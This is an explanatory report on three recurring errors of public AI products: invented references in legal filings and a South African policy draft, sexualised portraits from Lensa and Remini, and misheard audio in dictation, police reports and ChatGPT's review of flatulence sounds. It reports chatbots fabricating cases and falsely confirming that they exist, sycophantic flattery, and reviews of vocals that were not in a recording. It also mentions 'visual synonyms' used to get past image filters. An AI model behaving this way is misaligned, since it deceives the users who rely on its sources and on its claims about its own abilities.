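# Recurring errors of public AI products: invented references, sexualised images and misheard sounds

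## How chatbots, image generators and speech tools work, and how they are tested before release

Chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in prose, sometimes cite papers, books and court cases that do not exist. Image generators, which make pictures from a written description, sometimes produce a sexualised picture when someone asks for a work portrait. Speech tools, which turn recordings into text or hold spoken conversations, sometimes produce words that nobody said. Developers test these products before release. The question throughout is whether they missed these errors in testing, found and reduced them, or found them and released the products anyway.

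### What counts as each error

A *fabricated reference* is a citation to a paper, book or court case that does not exist. Giving the wrong year for a real paper and citing a real paper that does not support the claim are separate errors. Checking whether a cited work exists is easier to do at scale than checking for either of these. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) audited the reference lists of scientific papers and looked only for titles that match no known publication. (LLM stands for "large language model", the type of system behind a chatbot.) This method does not catch a real title with an invented list of authors.

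This report classifies sexualised images by what the user asked for. *Unsolicited sexualised output* is a sexualised image produced in response to a request that did not ask for one. *Requested sexualised output* is a sexualised image that the user asked for and the product's safeguards should have refused. The wording of a request does not always show which of the two has happened. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes "visual synonyms", harmless words that a user chooses in order to get a forbidden picture, such as "red liquid" for blood. (A system card is a developer's report on a product's tests, known faults and safeguards at release.) The card distinguishes visual synonyms from prompts with no such intent, such as a request for a person enjoying a picnic in the park, which an early version of the image generator occasionally answered with something suggestive. A user who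 gets nudity through a visual synonym has requested it, even if no word in the prompt is sexual.

A *misheard sound* is text or a description that does not match the recording. The system may have made up a sentence from noise or silence, or mistaken a television in the next room for the person speaking.

Researchers use *hallucination* to mean fluent output that the input, the sources or the facts do not support. The term covers invented references and sentences that speech tools produce from silence. Developers usually treat sexualised images as a content safety problem instead, and this distinction matters when they decide which errors can delay a release.

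### How the systems produce text, pictures and transcripts

A language model assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given the tokens so far, w₁ to wᵢ₋₁, it returns a probability for each possible next token, p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁). Software picks one of the likely candidates, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Multiplying the probabilities of successive tokens gives the probability of the whole passage. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) points out that any model that can predict text can therefore also write it, but that good prediction and good writing are different goals.

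Developers build such a model in two stages, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) calls pretraining and post-training. In pretraining, they fit the model to a very large body of text until its probabilities resemble those of the text. In post-training, they refine it for use. OpenAI first trains the model on example answers. The model then produces responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

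A citation comes out of this process like any other string of words. The model produces a surname, then a year that often goes with that surname, then title words that suit the subject. Every step can be probable while the finished reference corresponds to nothing in any library, and the basic procedure includes no step that looks it up. (Kalai and colleagues argue that training and grading also reward a guess over an admission of ignorance.)

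Many image generators work by *diffusion*. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) explains that, during training, the developer repeatedly adds a little random noise to real pictures until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to predict the noise. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step. A separate network, called a text encoder, converts the prompt into a list of numbers, and *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes dozens of denoising steps that each use those numbers. *Finding DoRI* (2025) writes the network's noise estimate at step t as ε(xₜ, t, y), where xₜ is the half-finished picture and y is the encoded prompt. A short prompt such as "A portrait of a lawyer" leaves most of the picture open, including the clothes, pose and crop, so the model supplies these from patterns in its training pictures.

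Some image generators do not start from noise. When OpenAI added image generation to its GPT-4o model, it stated that the new generator was autoregressive, whereas DALL·E was a diffusion model (OpenAI, 2025). An autoregressive generator builds a picture piece by piece, with each piece depending on the earlier ones, much as a language model builds a sentence. Results from experiments on diffusion models therefore do not necessarily apply to newer products.

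Speech recognition tools process sound before they generate text. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained OpenAI's Whisper, for example, which was released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio paired with transcripts from the internet (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second segments and turns each into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound carries at each pitch over time. An encoder converts the chart into numbers, and a decoder then produces the transcript one token at a time. The probability of each token depends on the encoded sound, the text already written and a few task instructions (*Improving Rare-Word Recognition of Whisper in Zero-Shot Settings*, 2025).

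Radford and colleagues call the decoder an "audio-conditional language model", meaning that a recogniser of this type contains a model that writes text, with sound as one of its inputs. They also gave the decoder earlier parts of the transcript during training, hoping that context would help with ambiguous audio. They trained it to output a special marker for segments without speech. Whether Whisper produces text during a silence therefore depends partly on a learned prediction, which can be wrong.

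Some newer voice assistants work without a separate transcript. GPT-4o, for example, uses a single neural network to take in audio and produce audio, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). When such a product mishears a sound, the only sign may be an odd reply, because there is no transcript to compare with the recording.

### From model to product

Members of the public rarely use a model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, distinguishes GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers also write instructions that apply to every conversation. Search lets a chatbot retrieve real pages before it answers, and some image generators can search too. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes a mode that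 uses live web results while making a picture.

Filters check both what goes into the model and what comes out. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes three checks. First, a language model checks the request against policy and can refuse it. A second model, the monitor, then checks all the text and any uploaded pictures before generation starts. Finally, the monitor acts as an *output classifier*, checking the finished picture and blocking it if necessary before the user sees it. Speech is harder to block in time because the user hears the reply while the system is still producing it. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for a July 2026 voice product, describes checks that run during the conversation and can interrupt a reply, play a safety message or end the call.

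The layers can also introduce faults. With DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote vague prompts into detailed ones before passing them on, and OpenAI found that early versions sometimes added people to scenes when the user had not asked for any.

These filters look for content that breaks the developer's rules. They don't catch an invented court case in a polite paragraph, so the useful protections against fabricated references are training and search. Test results can also depend on which version of a product was tested. Outside testers used DALL·E 3 through both ChatGPT and the interface for programmers, and OpenAI warned that the two had different safeguards and could give different results.

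### The path to release

*Pre-release testing* is everything a developer does to find faults before the public gets the product. It begins during post-training, when developers typically alternate between adjusting the model and testing it until the results meet their specification. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew a faulty ChatGPT update, describes the later steps in detail.

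Testing starts with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. OpenAI uses them as a proxy for how useful a model will be. A benchmark score can hide the type of error being studied. Word error rate, the standard measure for speech recognition, counts every difference between the output and a reference transcript, and Radford and colleagues criticise it for penalising harmless formatting differences along with real mistakes. The test material can also be too clean. For GPT-4o's voice mode, OpenAI converted written test questions into synthetic speech and acknowledged that this might not capture background noise or people talking over one another.

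Staff who know the models well then talk with the new one, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". Safety evaluations follow, and for the most capable models or risky new features the company adds *red teaming*, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. For GPT-4o, it recruited more than 100 outside red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages. They worked in four phases from March to June 2024, starting with early versions and ending with the phone app that customers would use. In the DALL·E 3 card, OpenAI described red teaming as an exploration of what the system can do and said it was not meant to be a full assessment of the risks.

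A trial with a limited number of users brings in requests that no tester thought of. OpenAI gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to small groups on ChatGPT and the chat platform Discord, analysed more than 100,000 requests, and reused some of the prompts as test material. It used a language model to write additional prompts for unintended sexualised pictures, because natural examples were hard to find. OpenAI tries out updates to ChatGPT in A/B tests, in which some users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with those of everyone else.

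Larger launches come with a system card. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards for successive versions of its image and voice products. After release, developers monitor complaints and usage and change the product. They also use material from live use in the next round of tests. For GPT-6 Astra, a text model from September 2026, OpenAI tested with difficult requests from production and from human red teamers.

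Some tests can block a launch, while others only inform the decision. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that its safety evaluations, which focused on harm by malicious users, could block a launch, but that it had used hallucination tests more to track progress than to hold back a release. In the same post, it promised to start treating hallucination as a possible reason to block a launch. Until then, a chatbot could meet the formal conditions for launch even if its developer knew that it made things up.

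### Missed, reduced and accepted faults

A *missed* fault is one that testing did not find. The ChatGPT update of April 2025, later withdrawn, is nearly a pure example. It made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, benchmark results were good, and trial users liked the new version. Some expert testers said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but nobody identified the fault, and managers went ahead because of the benchmark and trial results. The company finished the rollout on a Friday, saw the problem by Sunday and began to reverse the update on Monday.

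While developing Whisper, Radford and colleagues noticed that it put plausible but almost always wrong speaker names into transcripts. It had learned to do this from internet transcripts, many of which name the speaker, though 30 seconds of audio seldom reveal a name. The researchers trained it briefly on transcripts without speaker names and report that the behaviour went away. Most fixes are less complete. When DALL·E 3's output classifier flagged a sexualised picture, OpenAI had the system rerun the prompt and steer away from similar images. This made unsolicited sexualised images less common but did not eliminate them, and OpenAI accepted the remainder.

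An *accepted* fault is one the developer knew about when it released the product. OpenAI listed several in the GPT-4o system card. Poor audio, background noise and echoes had weakened the model's safeguards in testing, and the countermeasures were "nascent or still in development". This finding concerned the safeguards, not how accurately the model heard, but it shows that testers had found problems with noise before launch. Accepting a fault is not always careless, since a developer may think it rare or mild, or find that a stricter filter would spoil too many harmless pictures.

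An outsider needs a document from the time of release to tell the three apart. If a system card describes a fault, the testers knew about it. If the card leaves the fault out, that is only weak evidence that they didn't, since the developer may have found it and not reported it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies keep much of what they learn in internal evaluations undisclosed.

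### What different kinds of evidence measure

A reported case, such as a lawyer's filing that cites a nonexistent judgment, shows that an error got past both the product and its user. It does not show how often such errors happen, because nobody knows how many times people used the product without one. Theory can predict that a type of error should occur, but only under assumptions that real products may not meet. Experiments can measure error rates, but the results depend on which prompts or recordings the researchers chose.

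Zhao and colleagues think experiments probably give an upper bound on how many bad references end up in print, because no author is there to discard bad suggestions. Their own count of papers is more likely a lower bound, because authors have already removed some bad references and the count misses misspellings and other small defects.

Developers tend to test their products on hard cases. OpenAI based its safety figures for ChatGPT Images 2.5 on prompts it wrote to provoke forbidden pictures, and it warns that the results do not show how often such prompts arise in ordinary use. The results are mainly relevant to users who request sexualised images, and much less to those who ask for a work portrait and get a sexualised one. Using recordings from real users does not by itself make tests representative. OpenAI tested GPT-Live on real audio but built the tests around cases that its previous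 voice models had handled badly.

A *base rate*, the frequency of an error in ordinary use, also needs a unit. If one paper in a hundred contains a single fabricated reference and every paper lists fifty references, 1% of papers are affected but only 0.02% of references. Similarly, one invented sentence in the transcript of an hour-long recording can be counted as one faulty recording out of one, or as one faulty 30-second segment out of 120.

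## Reported cases of each error

Fabricated references are the best documented of the three errors because many of them appeared in court. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case the other side cites, and a judge can order anyone who cites a nonexistent case to explain under oath where it came from. Sexualised portraits and misheard sounds are usually documented only by a social media post and a journalist's follow-up.

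### *Mata v. Avianca*

In 2022 Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, saying that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. Avianca argued in January 2023 that he had sued too late under the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted to reply that a bankruptcy had paused the deadline. Schwartz had always practised in state courts, and his firm's research service gave him limited access to federal decisions. He had recently heard of ChatGPT and assumed it was "like a super search engine".

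In *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, issued in June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel used Schwartz's saved prompts and sworn testimony to reconstruct his exchange with the chatbot. Schwartz first told it to argue that a bankruptcy pauses the deadline. It responded with general remarks on the treaty and bankruptcy law and stated that the deadline was paused, but cited no cases. He then asked in several ways for court decisions that supported the point, and at one stage just asked for more cases. The chatbot, Castel wrote, "complied by making them up". Schwartz had worded all these requests as if such cases existed. Unlike a legal database search, which can return no results, a language model can always produce another likely word.

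Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the document and filed it on March 1. LoDuca had checked it for style and grammar but had read none of the cases. Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the cases, and listed seven. Castel's own search also failed. In April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions, and the lawyers handed in excerpts or purported copies of eight. They later admitted that ChatGPT had invented six of these.

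The longest discussion in Castel's order concerns *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 appeals court decision. It lists three real federal judges as its panel, one of whom sits on a different appeals court. Its docket number belongs to *Cornea v. U.S. Attorney General*, and its page reference belongs to another case.

The story in *Varghese* also changes from a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese to one by Anish Varghese, whom an airline had turned away from an overbooked flight. Castel called the legal analysis "gibberish". Another of the six, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with Washington state and cites itself as a precedent.

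*Varghese* itself contains three kinds of citation error. At least four of the decisions it cites do not exist. Two more have the name of a real case, but the reference leads to a different one. Others are real and correctly cited but irrelevant, including a ruling on penalties for lawyers' misconduct. Someone who checked only whether each case name was real would have missed the last two kinds.

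Schwartz could not find the full text of *Varghese* and did not tell the court. He also asked ChatGPT whether the case was real, and it answered that *Varghese* did "indeed exist" and was in the two main legal databases. In May, Schwartz presented this exchange as the reason he had trusted the citations. In June, he said he had asked only after the judge threatened penalties, when he already suspected the answer. Castel held these shifting accounts against him. He fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly and made them write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

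Castel thought the record would have looked quite different if the lawyers had owned up when Avianca first questioned the cases. OpenAI was not a party, and the proceedings were about lawyers' duties to the court, so they did not cover what the company had tested for.

### Lawyers on both sides in Mississippi

About two and a half years later, the same error appeared in a dispute over legal fees between Tom Withers, a Louisiana lawyer, and the city of Aberdeen, Mississippi. This time neither side noticed. Judge Sharion Aycock could not find some of the cited cases when she read the filings, and she raised the matter in an *Order to Show Cause* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2025). All four lawyers said they first learned of the problem from that order.

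The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi's *Sanctions Order* (2026), dated June 8, lists six nonexistent cases, four cited by the city and two by Withers. They look convincing because each has two parties, a court, a date and a page or database number, and several involve real Mississippi towns. The invented case number for *Buckner v. Walker* includes the letters SA, which also appear in the Withers case number and match Aycock's initials.

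Both lawyers who drafted the papers had used products sold for legal work. Kathleen Wilson, for Withers, wrote a brief with First Drafts, an AI program for drafting legal documents that she had used for about six months. Kathryn Williams, for the city, used research software that her firm discovered through a training course. She first told the court that it was built for the states where her firm usually worked, which did not include Mississippi, and then said that it covered the region. Aycock believed the first account. A gap in coverage might explain why the software invented Mississippi cases, but nobody tested that. The order does not identify the model behind either product.

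Williams also argued that her statements of law were correct even though the cases were not. Aycock gave her no credit for this and quoted another judge, who had called such an outcome a "stroke of pure luck". A chatbot's answer can be right about the law and still cite an invented source, so a test that checks only the statement of law will miss the fabrication.

Warnings and rules had not prevented the error. Williams's firm required its lawyers to check the software's output, and most of the training courses she attended in 2025 had covered AI. Wilson said she had not known that AI could invent cases, but Aycock did not believe her. In March 2026, two months after apologising at the hearing, Wilson filed two more documents citing nonexistent authorities in a Louisiana bankruptcy court, which sanctioned her on April 9.

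Judge Aycock barred Wilson and Williams from her district for two years and fined them $2,500 and $3,500 respectively. The two local lawyers, who had allowed their names on the papers without checking them, paid $1,000 each, and she removed all four from the case. Wilson told the Mississippi Free Press, "I think it's fair" (*AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case*, 2026). The clients lost their March trial date and had to find new lawyers. Judges have made the same kind of mistake. In October 2026, an appeals court took a different Mississippi case away from a judge whose own orders had cited a nonexistent case (Robinson, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, 2026).

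### A national policy with invented sources

No opposing lawyer checks the references in an official report, and an invented source can get through several rounds of approval. South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national policy on AI in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on April 10. Journalists at the news outlet News24 then checked its references and found that at least six were made up, but could not establish the exact number. Johan Fourie, an economic historian at Stellenbosch University, checked three of the six and also concluded that they did not exist.

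The Next Web reported that the list had 67 academic citations, so at least 9% were fabricated. It also reported that the journals were real and only the articles were invented, but Stuff, a South African technology site, reported that some of the journals did not exist either. The difference matters for checking, because an invented journal is easier to spot than an invented article in a real one.

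African Insider reported that the communications department first maintained that the discrepancies did not affect the substance of the policy. But its minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on April 26. SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026) quotes him as calling unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". This was his inference after an internal inquiry, and he named no product. Any prompts the drafters used have not become public, unlike Schwartz's. Malatsi promised consequences for the people responsible for drafting and quality control.

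South Africa formally withdrew its draft AI policy on June 12, according to ITWeb's *SA’s draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). Six bad references contributed to a delay of most of a year, since the public will not see a new draft before March 2027, according to Whitehead's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026).

Other institutions have had similar problems. *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity* (2026), from Stanford University's security centre CISAC, describes a White House health report that cited nonexistent studies and a report by the European cybersecurity agency ENISA with 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492. The ENISA figure is not comparable with the South African one, because an incorrect footnote is not necessarily a fabricated reference. The World Bank withdrew a report after an inquiry about nonexistent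 references, according to Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references*. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) recounts that the consulting firm faced criticism twice in 2025 over reports for governments, the second time in Canada.

### Portraits from Lensa

In November 2022 Lensa, a photo-editing app from Prisma Labs, introduced "magic avatars". Users upload photographs of their face or body, select a gender and pay for a batch of artistic portraits with labels such as "fairy princess", "cyborg" and "astronaut". Users in these cases did not write prompts, so they could not have asked for nudity through suggestive or disguised wording.

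In December 2022, Melissa Heikkilä, a reporter at *MIT Technology Review*, found that 16 of the 100 avatars an AI app made of her were topless and another 14 showed her in revealing clothes. She got fewer such images when she used the app's male content filters.

In *‘Magic’ AI Avatars Are Already Losing Their Charm* (O'Brien, 2022), Sarah White, a technology executive, says she bought three batches, 350 images in all, to find out why the app was sexualising her. She used full-length photographs in some cases and only her face in one batch. She was fully clothed in every photograph, but "a number" of the results were fully topless, and most enlarged her breasts, narrowed her waist or exaggerated other features. She estimated that she would have loved about a hundred of them if she had "looked appropriate from the shoulders down".

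Prisma Labs would not comment on individual users. A spokesperson apologised to anyone whose experience "did not turn out as expected" and said that results depended heavily on the quality of the inputs and that the company was taking measures against explicit content. The company also explained in its published FAQ that the underlying model, which came from another company, Stability AI, had learned from "unfiltered internet content" and reflected human biases.

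Heikkilä's comparison fits better with the explanation based on training data, in which the model has learned to associate pictures of women with nudity. If poor photographs were the main cause, changing the gender setting should not have made much difference. However, this is only one person's comparison, and batches vary by chance. Aylin Caliskan, who studies AI bias at the University of Washington, told O'Brien that such results were unsurprising, given the gender and racial biases researchers had found in image databases and models.

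Prisma Labs knew by December that its supplier had trained the model on unfiltered pictures. It is unclear from O'Brien's article whether the company knew this in November, or whether its staff had seen topless avatars before they launched the feature. If they had, they accepted the fault when they launched it. More than 17 million people had downloaded the app since the launch, but that figure does not show how many bought avatars or how many received a sexualised one.

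### Work headshots from Remini

Remini, a photo app that became popular in July 2023 for making professional headshots, also drew complaints. Fantasy styles such as anime or fairy princess, which might explain the nudity in Lensa's portraits, do not explain these complaints. Hagy (2023) reports in *Gen Zers are using apps like Remini and Canva* that users upload eight to twelve photographs, select their gender and choose a "model image", whose style and composition the app imitates. One category, "curriculum", contains models in business clothes.

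The artist Lana Denina uploaded photographs in which she was fully clothed. According to The Daily Dot, all of the resulting headshots she shared showed considerable cleavage, and in one she wore an unbuttoned blazer with nothing underneath. Denina wrote that she had tried "all the corporate templates" and had repeated the attempt several times, so a single unlucky picture or badly chosen template is unlikely to be the explanation.

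A second user, Adesa, replied with a headshot of her own that also showed an unbuttoned blazer with nothing underneath. She asked how the model image she had chosen and the photograph she had uploaded could have produced cleavage. Her question implies that neither showed any, in which case the generator added it. The two blazer pictures are similar enough to suggest a recurring pattern in how the app filled in clothes, but two pictures are weak evidence.

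Denina blamed racial bias, writing that the app had sexualised her because of features that people had fetishised for centuries. The Daily Dot presented the problem as one that affected women of color. The women's cases are consistent with racial bias but cannot establish it, because the article does not compare them with white women who used the same templates. O'Brien's Lensa article included complaints about sexualised bodies and, separately, about lightened skin, so gender and race may both matter. An experiment to separate their effects would have to vary them one at a time.

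Hagy reported in *Fortune*, which had also tried the app, that it smoothed skin unnaturally, made bodies thinner and distorted hands, but she reported no sexualised headshots. A journalist can therefore use a product, collect other people's complaints and still miss this error, and so can a developer whose testers do not resemble the users it affects. Remini did not immediately respond to Hagy's questions. The Daily Dot also contacted the company but printed no reply.

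After Denina posted the sexualised headshots as evidence, strangers harassed her, and she had to block at least 30 people. Such harassment may discourage other users from reporting sexualised portraits, whereas a lawyer can report an invented case in an opponent's brief without embarrassment.

### "Trump" for "racist"

In February 2025, iPhone users posted videos of themselves saying "racist" to Apple's dictation feature. The phone briefly displayed "Trump" and then replaced it with the correct word. Apple acknowledged a problem with the speech recognition model and said it was releasing a fix.

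Dictation software often displays a provisional guess while a person is still speaking and revises it as more sound arrives. Apple attributed the fault to this process, saying that the model could first show a word that partly sounded like the right one and that the fault also affected other words containing an "r" sound. Peter Bell, a professor of speech technology at the University of Edinburgh, told the BBC that he did not find this plausible and suspected that someone had tampered with the system. John Burkey, who had worked on Apple's assistant Siri, told *The New York Times* that the fault looked like a prank.

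The videos are good evidence of what the phone displayed, since many people could repeat the test. They don't show whether the cause was an accidental confusion of sounds or a deliberate change, because both would look the same on the screen. If it was sabotage, Apple's testers may have had no reason to look for it. A test that compared only finished transcripts would have missed the error, because the final text in the videos was correct.

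### The officer who became a frog

In late 2025, police in Heber City, Utah, were testing software that writes reports from body camera recordings. In one report, the software wrote that an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Rick Keel explained in FOX 13 News' *How Utah police departments are using AI to keep streets safer* that the Disney film *The Princess and the Frog* had been playing in the background, and that both the camera software and the report-writing software had picked it up.

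The department was trying two products, Code Four and Draft One, and Keel's quoted explanation of the error does not name either. Readers may blame Code Four because FOX 13 News discusses it straight after the frog. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* repeats the story from FOX 13 News and names no software. The two reports agree on the town and the film, but Axios relied on the same interview with Keel, so its report is not independent confirmation.

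| Detail | FOX 13 News | Axios |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the story | Interview with Keel | FOX 13 News |
| Town | Heber City | Heber City |
| Film | *The Princess and the Frog* | *The Princess and the Frog* |
| Software | Two products on trial; unclear which one erred | An unnamed AI program |
| What went wrong | The software picked up the film | The program took film dialogue to mean that the officer had become a frog |

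Axios is more specific than Keel about how the error happened, and neither outlet quotes the police report. If Axios is right, the speech recognition may have transcribed the film's dialogue word for word, and the report-writing model then wrote it up as events at the scene. Word error rate would not count such a mistake, because the transcript would match the recording.

FOX 13 News watched the department stage a mock traffic stop to see whether the software would produce another strange report. The new report was fairly normal but still needed corrections. A mock stop without a television in the background does not repeat the conditions that caused the first error. Keel said the incident had taught the department how important it is to correct the reports. He also estimated that the software saved him six to eight hours a week, and officials planned to keep using one of the products.

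The mention of a frog in the report is an easy error to notice. If the television had been showing a crime drama, the software might have added a threat or a weapon instead, and an officer in a hurry could have missed it.

### ChatGPT as a music critic

In April 2026 the YouTuber Jonas Čeika uploaded an audio file of flatulence sounds to ChatGPT and asked what it thought of "my music". ChatGPT replied with praise for the recording's late-night, slightly eerie mood and homemade texture, and compared it to music for a film's closing credits. Čeika posted the exchange, and two journalists tried it themselves.

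PC Gamer's *ChatGPT will praise the mood and 'bedroom/DIY texture' of fart sounds* (2026) tested ChatGPT with a YouTube link to the same 37 seconds of sound. ChatGPT rated the idea 7 out of 10 and the execution between 5.5 and 6, praised the melody, and criticised the structure and mixing. It then offered a second-by-second breakdown, which the reporter accepted. The breakdown continued to 1 minute 20 seconds, 43 seconds after the recording ends.

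For Gizmodo's *If You Make Fart Music, ChatGPT Will Be the Most Supportive Girlfriend*, the reporter used a different flatulence sound, eight seconds long, and renamed the file "My Song" so that the name would not reveal what it was. ChatGPT commented on the bass and offered advice about the vocals, although the recording had no vocals. The reporter then submitted another flatulence sound and described it as a new recording of the song. ChatGPT called it "a clear step up", with clearer sound and more confident vocals.

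ChatGPT's replies described singing, bass and an extra 43 seconds that were not in the recording. The obvious explanation is flattery, which ChatGPT has a history of, as the update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 showed. But flattery explains only the friendly tone, and some of the replies were critical. If ChatGPT had heard the recording, it could have flattered the user by praising the comic timing.

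More likely, the model had little or no usable information about the sound and wrote a review that would suit almost any amateur song. ChatGPT described both PC Gamer's link and Gizmodo's file as "intentional" and not just thrown together, although the two recordings were different. The improvements it reported in Gizmodo's second file matched what the reporter had said about the file and had no basis in the sound.

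None of this proves that the audio never reached the model. A product may receive a file and fail to decode it, reduce it to a few crude measurements, or process it properly and describe it badly. With a YouTube link, the chatbot may have had only the title and the text of the page, and Čeika's file may have been handled differently from PC Gamer's link. OpenAI could find out from its records. An outsider could learn something by submitting silence, speech and a well-known song under the same neutral file name, and asking for the length and instruments of each before asking for an opinion.

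Gizmodo tried two other chatbots. xAI's Grok also commented on a voice and lyrics that were not there, while Anthropic's Claude replied that it could not listen to audio. Claude's reply shows that a chatbot can say it lacks an ability even when the user assumes it has one. If ChatGPT could not hear these files, its error resembled a fabricated reference, because in both cases the user asked for something the system could not supply and the system produced a convincing imitation.

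### What a reported case can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that an error happens. It also includes details that a percentage leaves out, such as the real judges on an invented panel or the compliments for a nonexistent singer. Developers can turn these details into tests. Castel's order quotes several of Schwartz's prompts, so anyone can give them to a newer chatbot and look up the cases it cites.

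Reported cases are a poor guide to how often an error occurs, because someone has to notice the error, recognise its cause and decide to make it public. An invented court case in a legal filing has a fair chance of being noticed, although four lawyers in Mississippi missed six of them. An invented source in an unpublished office memo might never be noticed. Funny errors also spread further than dull ones, which is why the national press covered a police report that said an officer had turned into a frog, but probably would not cover one with a wrong street name.

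Of the 100 avatars the app made from Heikkilä's photographs, 30 were nude or revealing. Because they all depict one person, they are not 100 independent trials of the app, and a different user might have received none, or 60. Her figure is a rate per image for one customer, not the share of customers whom the app sexualised.

Reported cases are also weak evidence about causes. Prisma Labs cited the photographs, Denina cited racial bias and Apple cited similar sounds, and all three were directly involved. To choose between such explanations, a tester has to change one condition and keep the others the same. Heikkilä's switch to the male filters and Gizmodo's neutral file name were limited attempts at this.

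A single case does not show whether the developer had seen the error before release, but the dates show that some errors were publicly known before later cases occurred. *Mata v. Avianca* made invented court cases famous in June 2023, more than two years before the Mississippi lawyers filed theirs, and the complaints about Lensa came seven months before those about Remini. Developers of later products may have failed to test for these errors before release, but they had little excuse for not knowing they were possible.

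## Theories of why these systems invent

The most developed theory is about chatbots. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, argue that a language model would invent some answers even if every sentence in its training data were true, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing. The theory for speech tools is simpler and based on probability. Headshot generators have no comparable theory, but it is easy to see how the way they work could produce sexualised images.

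### Recognising a real title and writing one

Kalai and colleagues compare judging whether a statement is valid with writing a valid statement. Writing is at least as hard, because anyone can turn a model that writes into one that judges: look up the probability it gives a statement, and accept the statement if that probability is above a threshold. They set the threshold at 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible but wrong statements. They then imagine a judging test in which half the statements are valid ones from the training data and half are random errors. A model that does badly on this test must also write errors:

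error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in judging) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the training data.

Suppose a user asks for the title of a paper that never appeared in training, and that 10,000 titles are plausible but only one is correct. A model with no information about the paper gives each title a probability of 1 in 10,000. This is below the threshold of 1 in 9,999, so the judge rejects every title. Its only mistake is rejecting the real title, but that title makes up half the test, so the judge's error rate is 50%. The formula then gives an error rate of 99.99% or more when the model writes a title itself. This matches the model's expected behaviour, since it would pick a wrong title 9,999 times out of 10,000.

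The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", and the term δ accounts for that. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often those statements occur in the training data. If such questions are always followed by a title in the training text, a model that always declines to answer has a δ of 1, and the formula no longer implies that it must make errors. But pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could predict the text better just by rescaling its probabilities.

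Kalai and colleagues say that errors are inevitable only for *base models*, which have only been pretrained. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never invent anything. Their theory therefore doesn't show that a finished chatbot has to cite papers that don't exist.

### Papers that appear only once

A base model's expected error rate depends on how much its training data left out, which Kalai and colleagues estimate with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If many items in a sample appear exactly once, there are probably many others that the sample missed. Their *singleton rate* is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. For facts that follow no pattern, the error rate should be at least about as high as the singleton rate.

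Take a training set with 100 million statements, each giving the title of some paper. Twenty million papers appear once, and four million better-known papers appear 20 times each. The singleton rate is 20 million divided by 100 million, or 20%. (Dividing by the 24 million different papers would give 83%, which is the wrong figure, because the theory assumes that questions about famous papers come up more often.)

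The full theorem subtracts a correction for sample size, (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of statements. Here the correction is about 1.5 percentage points. The theorem also subtracts δ and a term that is tiny when there are thousands of possible wrong titles. A well-calibrated base model would therefore give a wrong title at least 18.5% of the time. With only one million statements and the same singleton rate, the correction would be almost 12 points, and the minimum error rate would fall to about 8%.

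The number of papers that appear once in the training data indicates how many papers the data missed. The model may have memorised the papers that appear once, so they are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong.

The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors, that there is one way to state each fact, and that the correct answer is random. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors in practice when the first two assumptions fail. The third is only partly true of titles, because a paper on bankruptcy law usually has a title about bankruptcy law. A model can use such patterns to write a plausible title, but not to determine which plausible titles exist. Users' questions may also differ from the training text. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca*, asked for cases supporting one narrow argument, and few or no such cases may have existed.

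*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) notes that models' references favour highly cited papers even more than human authors' references do. This fits the theory, because those papers appear most often in the models' training data.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards a guess

Post-training could teach a model to decline to answer when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues think the usual benchmarks discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

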